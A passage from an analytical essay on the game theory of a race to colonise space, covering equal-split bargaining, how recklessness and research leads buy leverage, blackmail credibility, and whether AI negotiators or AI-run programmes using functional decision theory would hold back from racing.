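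### Bargaining under threat

An agreement can prevent every bad launch and still reward the side that would have done the most damage. Economists often assume that each of two negotiators gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves. For two equal rivals with a first-mover share of 0.9, a race gives each 0.10 and a deal saves 0.80 in total, so each gets another 0.40 and ends with 0.50.

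The result changes if one side minds the race less. In the earlier example, where Blue wanted to think carefully about its probes' goals and Red cared only about hardware, the race gave Red 0.62 and Blue 0.10. A deal would save the remaining 0.28, and splitting that equally would leave Red with 0.76 and Blue with 0.24. Red would get about three-quarters of the stars without launching any hasty probes, because Blue knows Red could launch them.

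A willingness to risk destroying the prize can be even more valuable. Suppose only one side can win control of the stars. Red values its own victory at 3, Blue's at 2 and a disaster with no winner at 0. Blue values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0. Red moves first, then Blue, and each may gamble, surrender or pass. A side that gambles has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

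Blue would gamble if it had the chance, because gambling is worth 1.8 to it and passing is worth 1.5. Red can foresee this, so it expects only 1.2 from passing, based on the 60% chance that Blue wins. Gambling first is worth 1.8 to Red and surrendering is worth 2, so Red surrenders. Blue wins everything because Red cares more about avoiding disaster. Red can't copy Blue's strategy, because its threat to risk a disaster would be less believable.

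MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same problem in blackmail. A group that values many lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them, so technology that makes such threats easier favours reckless and callous groups. A careful side might protect itself by committing never to give in. But if the reckless side had already committed to carrying out its threat, the two commitments would cause the disaster both sides were trying to use as leverage.

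Negotiation also gives each side a reason to become stronger before talks begin. In the example where Red has a three-year lead, splitting the saving equally gives Red 0.81 and Blue 0.19. Red's research lead therefore gives it 31 percentage points more than an equal division would, even if nobody launches early. The sides then race earlier, while developing AI and industry, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead at that stage. An agreement on shares prevents this only if the sides reach it before they know who is ahead.

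### Whether AI negotiators would race at all

Advanced AI might make some of these agreements easier to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI diplomats could negotiate using secret information and then forget it, passing on only the agreed deal. Red and Blue could use such delegates to compare their research programmes, so that neither had to reveal its designs to prove how far ahead it was. Each would need good evidence that the other's delegate had forgotten what it learned.

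A bolder suggestion is that AI systems in charge of both programmes might not race even without a treaty. It draws on functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. If Red's AI and Blue's AI reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice. They wait because if both wait, each side gets better probes and the same territory as if both had launched early.

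How long this restraint lasts depends on how confident each AI is that the other will make the same choice. Suppose the first-mover share is 0.9 and Red's AI is 90% confident that Blue's AI will choose as it does. Otherwise, it expects Blue to hold back today and launch tomorrow. Red's AI would wait until probes reached about 85% of full quality, in year 3.8. If both launched at that point, the loss would be 15% instead of 80%. With 99% confidence, they would wait until quality reached 98%. Restraint becomes harder as the probes improve, because going first wins more while further waiting adds less.

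The suggestion also assumes that the AI systems have the authority to wait, that nobody on either side will overrule them or replace them with systems that race, and that the two sides' systems are in similar positions. If Red is three years ahead, it faces a different choice from Blue, and two systems that reason identically might still disagree about whether the lead entitles Red to a larger share.
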